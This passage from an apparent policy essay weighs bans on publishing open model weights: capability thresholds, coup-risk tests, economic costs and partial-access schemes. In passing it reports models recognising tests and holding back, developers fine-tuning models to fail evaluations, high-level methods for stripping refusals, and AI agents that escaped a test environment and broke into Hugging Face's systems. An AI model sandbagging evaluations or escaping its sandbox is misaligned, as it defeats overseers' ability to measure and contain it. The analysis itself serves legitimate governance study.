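Sixfold is only a central estimate. Across the three families, estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year. The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate because they lacked the data to test whether it varies with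 scale. Legislators can therefore expect a fixed threshold to become looser, but they cannot say how fast.

The 10^26 line already looks too high. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that the strongest Claude models may still have used more. Even so, a ban starting at 10^26 would not have applied to most of the models a leading company released that year.

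Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large closed model, then 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model may have many of the same abilities, but its own training falls far below a threshold of 10^26. California counts the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, which covers fine-tuning but perhaps not training a new model on another's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate because compute from other sources may distort the relationship between training compute and capability. A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, but officials would have to find out which larger model the developer used and how much compute went into training it.

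Users can also get more ability from a model by running it with more computation. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The highest score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That difference comes partly from extra training and partly from the computation used to answer each question. A regulator cannot count the computation used for answers before release, because it depends on how much users choose to use.

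### Size and pretraining loss

Parameter count is the easiest measure to verify, but it is a weak indicator of danger. Özcan and colleagues reported that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they consider size an imperfect proxy for capability. A developer can stay under a size limit by distilling a larger model or by training a small one for longer. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so the limit would permit the models that the most people could use. Parameter count is therefore better for exempting very small models than for identifying dangerous ones.

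Some AI companies are considering another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response.

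Loss falls when training methods improve as well as when compute grows, so a threshold based on loss should stay useful longer than one based on compute. But reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, does not affect loss. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone attack a hospital's network. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

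### Scores, ranks and distances

Benchmarks measure ability more directly than compute does, but most stop being useful within months or a few years because the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho and colleagues get around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They model each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the researchers could compare models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI's index uses this approach.

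A threshold on such an index would still need frequent revision. If the leading models gained 14 points a year, they would pass a threshold set 7 points above today's best score in about six months. The index is also imprecise. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, with a 90% confidence interval from 133.0 to 138.0, a range equal to about four months of progress.

A single score can also understate the ability a ban is meant to limit. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' results in particular fields with their overall scores. If a ban were meant to prevent cyberattacks, a model that is better at software engineering than its overall score suggests could fall below the threshold and still be too dangerous to release. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into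 two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

Developers normally want high scores, but a ban would give those who plan to publish a model's weights a reason to want lower ones. They could easily lower a score by fine-tuning the model to fail at certain tasks, and someone else could train the ability back after publication. Testers would therefore need to fine-tune the model themselves before scoring it.

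A law could instead bar models by rank, such as the ten best in the world. This rule would never go out of date, but it would bar the best models even if they were harmless, and allow a dangerous one once ten others surpassed it. Small measurement errors could also decide which models it covered. Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year. Rank makes more sense as a way to delay publication. If developers could publish weights only a year after a comparable closed model appeared, defenders would have that year to prepare.

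A threshold based on how far a model's capabilities exceed those of the best open model comes closest to measuring marginal risk. Testers can compare the two models directly, since one is already public. But small increases in capability could still add up over successive releases, and any more capable open release, including a foreign one, would raise the threshold for everyone else.

### Tests of dangerous capability

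For a ban, the most relevant tests measure how much a model helps someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices try to carry out a simulated sequence of steps from a biological attack. Some have the model and others do not, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

Such trials need many participants to produce a clear result. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it. The estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22. If the law barred models that raised success by more than 5 points, this result would not establish whether the model was over the limit.

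A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a determined attacker might get more. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, perhaps by holding back. Testers with the weights can train a model to do its best on the task, but they can't be sure the training worked. Older tests also become less informative, because once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can't distinguish a model that gives attackers slight help from a model that gives them a great deal.

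Even a good test result at release is only a lower bound on what the model can later be made to do. Ho and colleagues note that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation used at run time. People will keep improving all three after release, and they can also fine-tune the weights.

These problems make capability tests hard to put into law. A statute that names a particular test will soon be out of date, while one that bars "dangerous" models leaves the decision to whoever designs the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of an OpenAI policy proposal, which gives far more detail on how federal rules would override state law than on how to define thresholds or measure models against them.

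Independent testers may also be unable to show the public how they reached their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research at the company, but testers of dangerous capabilities would have similar secrets to protect.

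Some developers already set capability thresholds voluntarily. Their frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. For open-weight models, such a threshold is close to a rule against release, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI used o3, a model below its "High" capability level, as a yardstick for gpt-oss, which implies that it would withhold the weights of a model at or above that level.

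Meta's early 2025 framework was more explicit. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack unless it could first reduce the risk. But Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing its assessments, and that Meta released its most advanced open models of 2025 without one. They also note that one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

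### Which abilities threaten human control

Thresholds for biological and cyber harm make sense if the law is meant to preserve a model's refusal to help with such attacks, but they are less suitable if it mandates a disposition that protects human control. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, automated research and loss of control of AI systems, but not a model's ability to replace officials, soldiers or workers.

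A model can be safe when judged by its biological capabilities but dangerous when judged by its ability to run a government, or the reverse. If a developer filtered virology out of the training data, the model might pass the biological test but still have every skill needed to run a ministry. A specialised biology model could be too dangerous to publish but useless for administering a country.

Replacing officials, soldiers and workers requires different things. To replace officials, a group needs a model that can handle administrative work for weeks with few errors. To replace soldiers, it also needs drones or robots, and restricting those might be more effective than restricting weights. Companies replace workers when a model does acceptable work for less money, so a threshold based on the risk of job losses would have to include the cost of running the model. Ho and colleagues' capability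 scores leave out price and speed.

A suitable test for coup risk would measure how many people a group attempting a coup would still need. Researchers could simulate a government office for a month, give the staff a model with its refusals removed, and find the smallest number of people who could keep the work up to its usual standard. If 10 people could run an office of 200, the other 190 could no longer stop an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out. The simulation should include missing records, contradictory instructions and staff who object, because a model that can handle only tidy paperwork would leave the group dependent on people for everything else.

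The test has to last for weeks because small differences in reliability compound over many steps, and a benchmark of single steps would barely show them. Suppose a job has 200 steps, and any mistake requires a person to intervene. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish without help in about 13% of attempts (0.99^200). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so in about 82%.

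Some existing measures cover parts of this. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons rose with their capability scores and were doubling roughly every five months in 2025. However, METR's tasks come mainly from software and related technical work. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, includes tasks from 44 occupations, but grades individual pieces of work and does not test whether a model could keep an office running.

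Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Governments could measure their ministries in the same way. The results would show how much work officials had already handed over to AI, though a group planning a coup might be able to hand over much more.

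A regulator could combine these methods into a test of how well a model could replace officials. Choosing the threshold would still be difficult, because nobody knows how many officials a group would have to replace before a coup became much more likely.

### One model under four thresholds

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model called Heron, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. With its refusals removed, Heron gives little help with pathogens or hacking, but it lets 10 people run an office that normally needs 200. With the best existing open model, the same office would need 120. Heron scores 161 on a general capabilities index, and the existing model scores 158. Suppose also that the legislature wants to block models that would make a coup much easier, and that Heron is one of them.

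| Threshold | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Publish | An equally capable model a year earlier would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, so the same rule would have barred it |
| An index score above 160 | Bar | The result is right by luck: mathematics raised Heron's score, and a model with the same office skills but weaker mathematics would pass |
| Meaningful help with biological or cyber attacks | Publish | The test is right about those attacks but does not measure administrative work |
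| More than 5 index points above the best open model | Publish | The difference in general ability is small, but the difference in administrative ability is large |

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would block Heron, but also many models that are far less useful for a coup. Lowering the permitted distance to 2 index points would block Heron too, along with models whose only advantage was in mathematics. It would be better to measure the distance by the number of people needed for a coup. A law barring any model that more than halved the number needed with existing open models would block Heron, which reduces it from 120 to 10.

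### Margins, reviews and authority

A law can combine thresholds, using an easy-to-measure one to select models for testing and blocking publication only on the test results. Training compute works well for the first step because developers know it early. If officials set the compute threshold too low, the developer of a harmless model loses some weeks to testing but can still publish. The law should also require tests for any model that scores close to the best open ones, because efficient training or distillation can produce a capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

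The test threshold should be lower than the level that officials consider dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 170 points on an index, the measurement could be off by 2.5 points, and better tools and fine-tuning could add 5 points over the model's useful life. The threshold should then be 162.5. This 7.5-point margin equals about six months of progress at the recent rate, and it would block some models that would never have become dangerous. A smaller margin would be reasonable if testers had already fine-tuned the model thoroughly and given it good tools.

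California law requires an annual review of its definition, and Anthropic proposes that an agency review its criteria at least annually. Annual review is too slow for a compute threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold will be six times too high just before each annual review, or about 2.4 times too high if reviews happen every six months. Lowering the threshold automatically would not work well either, because the rate of improvement is so uncertain. Two years after a legislature chose 10^26, the equivalent threshold could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26.

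The pace of progress can also change between reviews. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. In simulations, their method for detecting such changes could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where no acceleration had occurred. The method is accurate enough to trigger an early review, but not to move the threshold automatically.

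Agencies can usually change a numerical threshold faster than legislatures can. Under current California law, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. *SB 1047*, by contrast, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition every year by regulation. In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state, rather than companies, set the baseline standards, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

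An agency with the power to set the threshold would face heavy lobbying. Lambert expects the permitted level of capability to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby more effectively. Fear of blame could also make officials reluctant to raise the threshold or end a delay.

The law should therefore let the agency tighten the threshold quickly but require a reason to keep it tight. If the agency tightens it too late, nobody can recall the weights that developers have already published, whereas if it relaxes it too late, developers and users lose some months of access. The law could let the agency lower the threshold immediately for 90 days, after which the change would lapse unless the agency published evidence for it. It could also require the agency to raise the threshold at each regular review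 unless the agency could identify a specific harm that the higher level would permit.

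## What a ban costs, and how much narrower access recovers

After a ban on publishing weights, people who already use open models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can keep running their copies, but they lose the models that would have come next. The cost of a ban, C in the decision rule, therefore starts small and grows each year as closed models improve and the last legal open ones fall behind. It also depends on the threshold, because if the threshold is high, developers can still publish the smaller models that many businesses and researchers use.

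The estimates below assume that the ban works and nobody abroad publishes an equivalent model. If somebody does, users lose less because they can download that model, but the ban also prevents less harm.

### Prices and competition

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, come closest to measuring the direct cost of a ban. They studied OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many AI providers and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the text there, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 if they had used closed models instead.

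According to an MIT Sloan summary of the same research, customers could have saved a much larger sum, about $25 billion a year, by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and performed at least as well. A ban would remove that option for future models, though it would not cost customers the full $25 billion, because they were not saving it. If a tenth of that switching would otherwise have happened, the ban would cost another $2.5 billion a year, more than the direct cost. Some switching has begun. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models, and one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

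Neither figure is an estimate of what a ban would cost today. The market has grown since 2025, which raises the cost, but existing open models would remain available, which lowers it. Nagle and Yue also leave out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned versions and models that people run on their own machines.

Open models can hold down the price of closed ones even if almost nobody switches, because a buyer who could credibly leave gets better terms (*Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026). DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Nobody has measured what closed models would cost without this pressure, but the savings from lower closed-model prices could easily exceed the direct savings from using open models. Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate of the 2025 market is $35.1 billion, and closed models took more than 95% of the revenue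 on OpenRouter. If that share holds across the market, a 5% rise in closed-model prices would cost customers about $1.7 billion a year.

Much of that $1.7 billion would be a transfer, because AI companies would gain most of what their customers lost. A legislature adding up costs to the whole country should count only any money that goes abroad and the work that people give up because of the higher price. If it also cares who gets the gains from AI, it should give the transfer some weight.

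The main reply is that several closed developers would still compete with one another, and older open models could still handle many tasks. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that customers tend to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume tasks. Sorting a shop's emails, for example, does not need a model above the threshold. Openness could also do economic harm. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes theoretical work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which rivals benefit from the knowledge in an open model, which can reduce investment and leave society worse off. Researchers have done little to test this.

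A ban's effect on innovation is mostly assumed. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies address it directly, and they infer that open models help innovation from research on open-source software. By one study's estimate, open-source software would add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. That figure is for shared code, which a ban on the most capable weights would not restrict. In a survey reported in the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, about 63% of companies were using open models, but this doesn't show how many of them would need a model above the ban's threshold.

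### Running a model on one's own machines

Some users want the weights because they cannot send their data to anyone else. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Foreign governments also worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to provide access to data. Chatham House reports that this risk is pushing middle powers towards open models and domestic computing.

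Others want a model that nobody can withdraw. In June 2026, a US export order required checks on foreign users, and Anthropic's Fable became unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks. The investor Tunguz describes that episode and a second one, in which SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor and OpenAI then told Cursor it would lose access to OpenAI's models. Competition can limit the damage from such a loss. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day.

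Armed forces have both concerns, and they also need to maintain equipment for decades. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) compares model weights to the technical data for a helicopter, without which only the original manufacturer can service it. The US Army took that problem seriously enough to reject an aircraft bid $3.6 billion below the winning one because the bidder had not met its requirements for open designs. With open weights, one company could retune a model that another had installed. CSIS calls this evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to measure the savings.

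A release ban could still allow developers to deliver weights privately. An army or a hospital group could sign a contract for a copy, keep it on secure machines and accept inspections. This would meet much of the need if developers agreed, but CSIS thinks closed developers are unlikely to hand over weights for other vendors to modify. Each private copy also increases the risk of theft.

Hardware also limits the loss. Florian Brand, who works on open models at Prime Intellect, points out that Kimi K3 needs a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load the weights (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*). A clinic that cannot afford such a server could not run the model privately even without a ban. Local control does not always make a service more dependable, either. CNAS (2026) notes that rules in the United Arab Emirates that kept data in the country limited customers' use of Amazon's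 backup capacity abroad. The organisations with the most to lose from a ban are therefore large ones with sensitive data, good security and work too difficult for existing open models.

### Research that needs the weights

Much of what is known about the weakness of refusals comes from open models. Thinking Machines cites three discoveries that required access to the weights. Automatically generated strings of text can make a model ignore its safety training. Researchers can remove refusals by suppressing a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The second discovery also gave attackers a cheap way to strip safeguards, but without such work governments might still believe refusals were secure.

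Most of this research does not need the largest models. According to Lambert, researchers now design much of their language model work around small Qwen models, which a ban with a high threshold would not cover. Most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier also used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

A ban would make it harder to find out whether results from small models hold for capable ones. A small model cannot run a ministry's paperwork for weeks, so nobody can use it to study whether a model that refuses to help with a coup keeps refusing over a task that long. Staff at closed companies could do the experiment, but outsiders could not check the result. Nobody has quantified this loss. Unlike the others, it would also make the ban itself harder to judge, because regulators would have less independent evidence about the models they are restricting.

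### National AI projects

Many governments build their own AI systems by fine-tuning somebody else's open model. The best figures come from the 2026 Sovereign AI Index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. It covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyzes the 50 that concern large language models. Among the 40 whose builders disclose their approach, 17 train a model from scratch, 19 start from an existing open model, and 4 do both.

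Some of those 23 projects use several existing models, which brings the total to 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's Whisper for 3. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Greece's Krikri are based on Llama. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Ukraine has chosen Gemma. CNAS (2026) updated the index in August and found that Llama was still the model projects most often built on, and that three-fifths of the foreign models they built on were American.

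A ban could affect these projects in two ways, since they publish models as well as download them. Of the 50 projects, 43 release their weights or have announced that they will. Most could continue for now, because they add a language and local knowledge to models well below the frontier. The exceptions are projects in countries such as Japan, India, Germany and South Korea, where developers are training models from scratch and aiming for the frontier. If those countries joined a ban, publishing their flagship models might be illegal.

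Governments can also train their own models instead of relying on foreign weights. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 projects that were training models from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. But fine-tuning an existing model costs a fraction as much, and most countries cannot expect to train a competitive one. CNAS also finds that governments generally take sovereignty to mean being able to run, modify and govern a model at home, without depending on a foreign company's service or licence. A hosted model gives them none of that independence, however good it is.

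Some of the loss may happen without a ban, so an estimate of the loss from a ban should count only the models that developers would otherwise have published. Meta decided that its Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release in its current form. Chavez saw signs that Alibaba was also becoming more closed, although Alibaba has since announced that its next large model will be open. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could restrict its developers' releases, and the start-ups and research institutions that depend on those releases are worried (The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026).

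### What attackers and defenders lose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models but could not, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Brand attributes the failure to the guardrails on GPT and Claude, while The Stack attributes it to government restrictions on the newest Claude models.

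Lambert considers the case one of the best arguments for leaving open models alone, but was discussing a ban on American companies using Chinese models. That ban would take the models away from defenders in the United States while attackers elsewhere kept them. A successful ban on publication would keep future models from both defenders and attackers. The case shows only that Hugging Face needed a model that would comply with its requests. A closed model with an exception for verified security teams could have met that need, if someone had arranged the exception before the attack.

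*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of open models in cyber defence. It tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which the model reads a report about an intrusion, searches computer logs for evidence and writes a rule to detect similar intrusions. The open GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 and cost $2 for all 50 tasks, while the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost $50. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in another complete run, so the researchers, who work at a security company, treat the best open and closed models as equal.

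The benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages per task had hidden part of this result. A model that ran out of messages scored zero for the whole task, including the steps it had completed. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out on 12 of its 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 once it had enough messages to finish.

These results suggest that defenders would lose less from a ban than the industry's letter implies. If open and closed models do the work equally well, defenders without new open models would still have a capable tool. They would pay about a dollar per task instead of four cents, which is trivial next to a security engineer's salary. Privacy and the freedom to modify the model matter more than price here. However, the study tested only 50 tasks of one kind, measured nothing about attack, and did not include Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

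Modified models have already proved useful to defenders. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks content against a written policy. A ban that made no provision for fine-tuning would hinder this kind of work. But neither example shows that defenders needed public weights, since a company could offer the same fine-tuning on its own servers.

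Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more is still disputed. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) expects defenders to benefit more, because they are more numerous, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it, while skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI. But Saxe also says that attackers avoid closed models because the companies monitor them, and that open models can be more useful to attackers after fine-tuning for offence. Those points support giving defenders wide access to closed models at least as strongly as they support publication. Saxe wants both, partly because he thinks it is risky for American companies to abandon the market for open models.

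OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes the opposite view. In August, he warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Defences are much harder to distribute in biology than in software. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei worries for this reason that biology favours the attacker, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. No experiment has yet compared the two sides, but the argument is stronger than the same argument about cyberattacks, because vaccine production is known to be slow and only the help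 that a model gives attackers is in doubt. A legislature could reasonably treat the two fields differently, and assume that publishing weights favours attackers in biology unless tests show otherwise.

### Whether a ban would concentrate power

A ban on open weights could concentrate power in a few hands, which is what training models to refuse to help with coups is meant to prevent. If nobody may publish a capable model, everyone who wants one depends on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Those companies and governments decide who gets access, what the models will do and what information to record about users. They could also use versions without the required refusals themselves, and outsiders who cannot examine the weights would struggle to find out.

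Some critics of unrestricted release share this worry with opponents of regulation. Thinking Machines, which considers indiscriminate release of weights unsafe, warns that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to govern the technology. Özcan and colleagues, who favour restricting dangerous models, acknowledge that some may never be safe to release and that most of the world might then go without them, but they think withholding them could still be the safest course.

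Power is already concentrating without a ban. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners, and Brand expects the most capable models to become steadily less accessible while models slightly behind them become cheap and common. A ban would take away those cheap, common models. A parliament that loses access to a closed model can now download one that is some months behind, but after five years of a strict ban it might have nothing comparable.

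Open weights are only a partial protection, though, because people need hardware to run them. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union only 5 to 6%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. A company with a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same public model. Open weights also would not stop the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because citizens' ability to download a model does not make a state need their work and taxes again.

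Supporters of a ban reply that hosted models can keep their safety training and stay under supervision. The company hosting a model can correct every copy at once. Regulators can find and inspect the few organisations that run the largest models, and require records from them. If a minister tried to use a hosted model to plan the arrest of judges, the model might refuse, and the attempt would leave a record.

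That works against a minister who is an ordinary customer, but not against one who controls the company or the regulator. Such a minister can use the supervision against journalists and opposition parties, because the records reveal what they have been asking.

The disagreement is largely about whether one bad actor is enough to cause the harm, or whether others with similar AI could stop it. Suppose five companies have capable models, and each has a 2% chance over ten years of falling under the control of people who would misuse them. If one is enough, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, and each additional holder of a capable model raises it. If the other four can stop the first, harm occurs only when all five fall under such control. The chance of that is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion, if the five events are independent.

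One attacker is enough to release an engineered pathogen, so spreading the capability makes that risk worse. Spreading it could help against a coup, because rivals may well be able to resist. But the companies holding the models would probably not fail independently, since a single government could put pressure on every company in its territory. Five companies in one country are therefore a much weaker safeguard than five in different countries. The rivals also have to be organisations that could do something with a capable model, such as courts, parliaments, regional governments and large newspapers. A million individual downloads would not necessarily create such rivals.

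A legislature that adopts a ban to protect human control should therefore also regulate the companies that keep the weights. Independent testers would need to examine the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. Courts and parliaments could have a legal right to their own copies of the models or to service from more than one supplier. A company should have to give reasons before cutting off a lawful customer, and the customer should be able to appeal. If a government will not accept such limits on itself and its suppliers, the concentration objection is strong enough to defeat the case for a ban meant to prevent coups, though not for one meant to prevent biological attacks.

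### Access short of publication

Developers can give some people more access than an ordinary hosted service provides without publishing the weights for everyone. They can also publish the weights later or with conditions. Each arrangement reduces different drawbacks of a ban.

| Arrangement | Prices | Private use | Research | National projects | Cyber defence | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
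| Early access for defenders | No help | No help | No help | No help | Helps the chosen organisations | No help |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Some help | No help | Some help | Some help | Some help | Little help |
| Weights for vetted researchers | No help | Research only | Helps approved researchers | Little help | Some help | Little help |
| Publication after a fixed delay | Helps, late | Helps, late | Helps, late | Helps, late | Helps defenders and attackers, late | Some help |
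| Publication with conditions on large hosts | Mostly preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Helps defenders and attackers | Mostly preserved |

Thinking Machines' plan combines several of these. Defenders first use the model through a service. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it, vetted safety researchers get access to its internal workings, and the public gets a monitored service. The company releases the weights last, if at all, and widens access only when the evidence supports it. It admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready. A government could not enforce the plan until somebody answered those questions.

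Giving defenders a model before attackers can get it works much better for software than for biology, because software flaws can be repaired faster than vaccines can be developed. Suppose hospitals need 60 days to repair a flaw that attackers can exploit as soon as they have the model. Two weeks of early access would cut the hospitals' exposure from 60 days to 46, and two months would eliminate it. If a vaccine takes two years, two months of early access would still leave people exposed for 22 months.

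There is some evidence that early access works for software. The staged release of GLM-5.3 included two weeks of evaluation with security partners. Z.AI reports that in work with Chinese security teams before publication, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity (SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*). On average the flaws were more than 26 years old. These figures count discoveries, not repairs, and attackers can still exploit an unrepaired flaw. Early access also favours organisations that the developer already knows, so a small water company would probably benefit only when its software supplier sent out a repair.

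**Hosted fine-tuning.** Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers train a model on their own data, with their own methods, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company claims this provides most of the benefits of openness, which may be true for a business that wants a better customer-service model. A ministry could use it to teach a model Greek or Arabic, but the ministry's data would still go to the company, and the company could still shut off the trained model. The service would not restore much price competition unless the developer licensed several companies to host the model, and each additional host would give someone another place to steal the weights.

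Hosted fine-tuning also best suits a rule requiring models to have a certain disposition, because the host can refuse to run an altered model that has lost it. The cost of checking would fall on customers, including the great majority who never tried to remove anything.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers let approved researchers download the weights of models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to science. They point to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give researchers access to sensitive genetic and health data under strict conditions. The proposal would let outside researchers repeat a company's safety tests and look for weaknesses inside the model. It would not help a start-up or a hospital that wanted to use the model in its daily work.

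A leak of model weights would be more damaging than a leak of medical data, since one stolen copy could become available to the whole world. If 100 institutions each had a 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. With ten institutions it would be about 5%. It is therefore hard to make a programme both secure and large enough to be fair to researchers outside famous universities. Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, which are secure environments where researchers can experiment without handling the raw weights. These would reduce the risk, and could serve most research if they let people examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. They would need funding, and an independent body should choose the researchers, because a company has little reason to admit its critics.

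**Publication after a fixed delay.** A rule could let developers publish any model after, say, a year. This would avoid arguments about evidence and give companies, universities and national projects a date to plan for. They would still get the models, but later. Nagle and Yue found that open models typically caught up with closed ones within three to six months, so adding a year's delay could leave users of open models up to 18 months behind. That would matter little to a shop using a model to sort emails, but a lot to a company competing to write software.

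If a release is delayed, people can still remove the model's safety training afterward, but the altered models will be older than the best unaltered ones. That may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders with newer models might be able to counter attackers with older ones. It is not enough for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the model will still be able to do so a year later. If the concern is a coup, the delay helps only if institutions use the year to prepare, for instance by deciding which government tasks always need a person's approval.

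**Conditions on large hosts.** Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under a licence with one unusual condition. A business that sells access to the model, and whose group has more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Everyone else may run, fine-tune and modify the model, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition.

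Almost everyone can still download the weights, so this arrangement avoids nearly all the drawbacks of a ban but barely affects an attacker, who can run the model privately or rent it from a small host. It would be useful in ordinary business use. A government could similarly require large hosts to check that every model they serve has the mandated disposition, and this rule would reach many companies that never run a model themselves. The reviewer would have to be public and independent, because American cloud companies are unlikely to welcome inspections by a Chinese competitor, and a developer that designs its own review could use it to keep rivals out.

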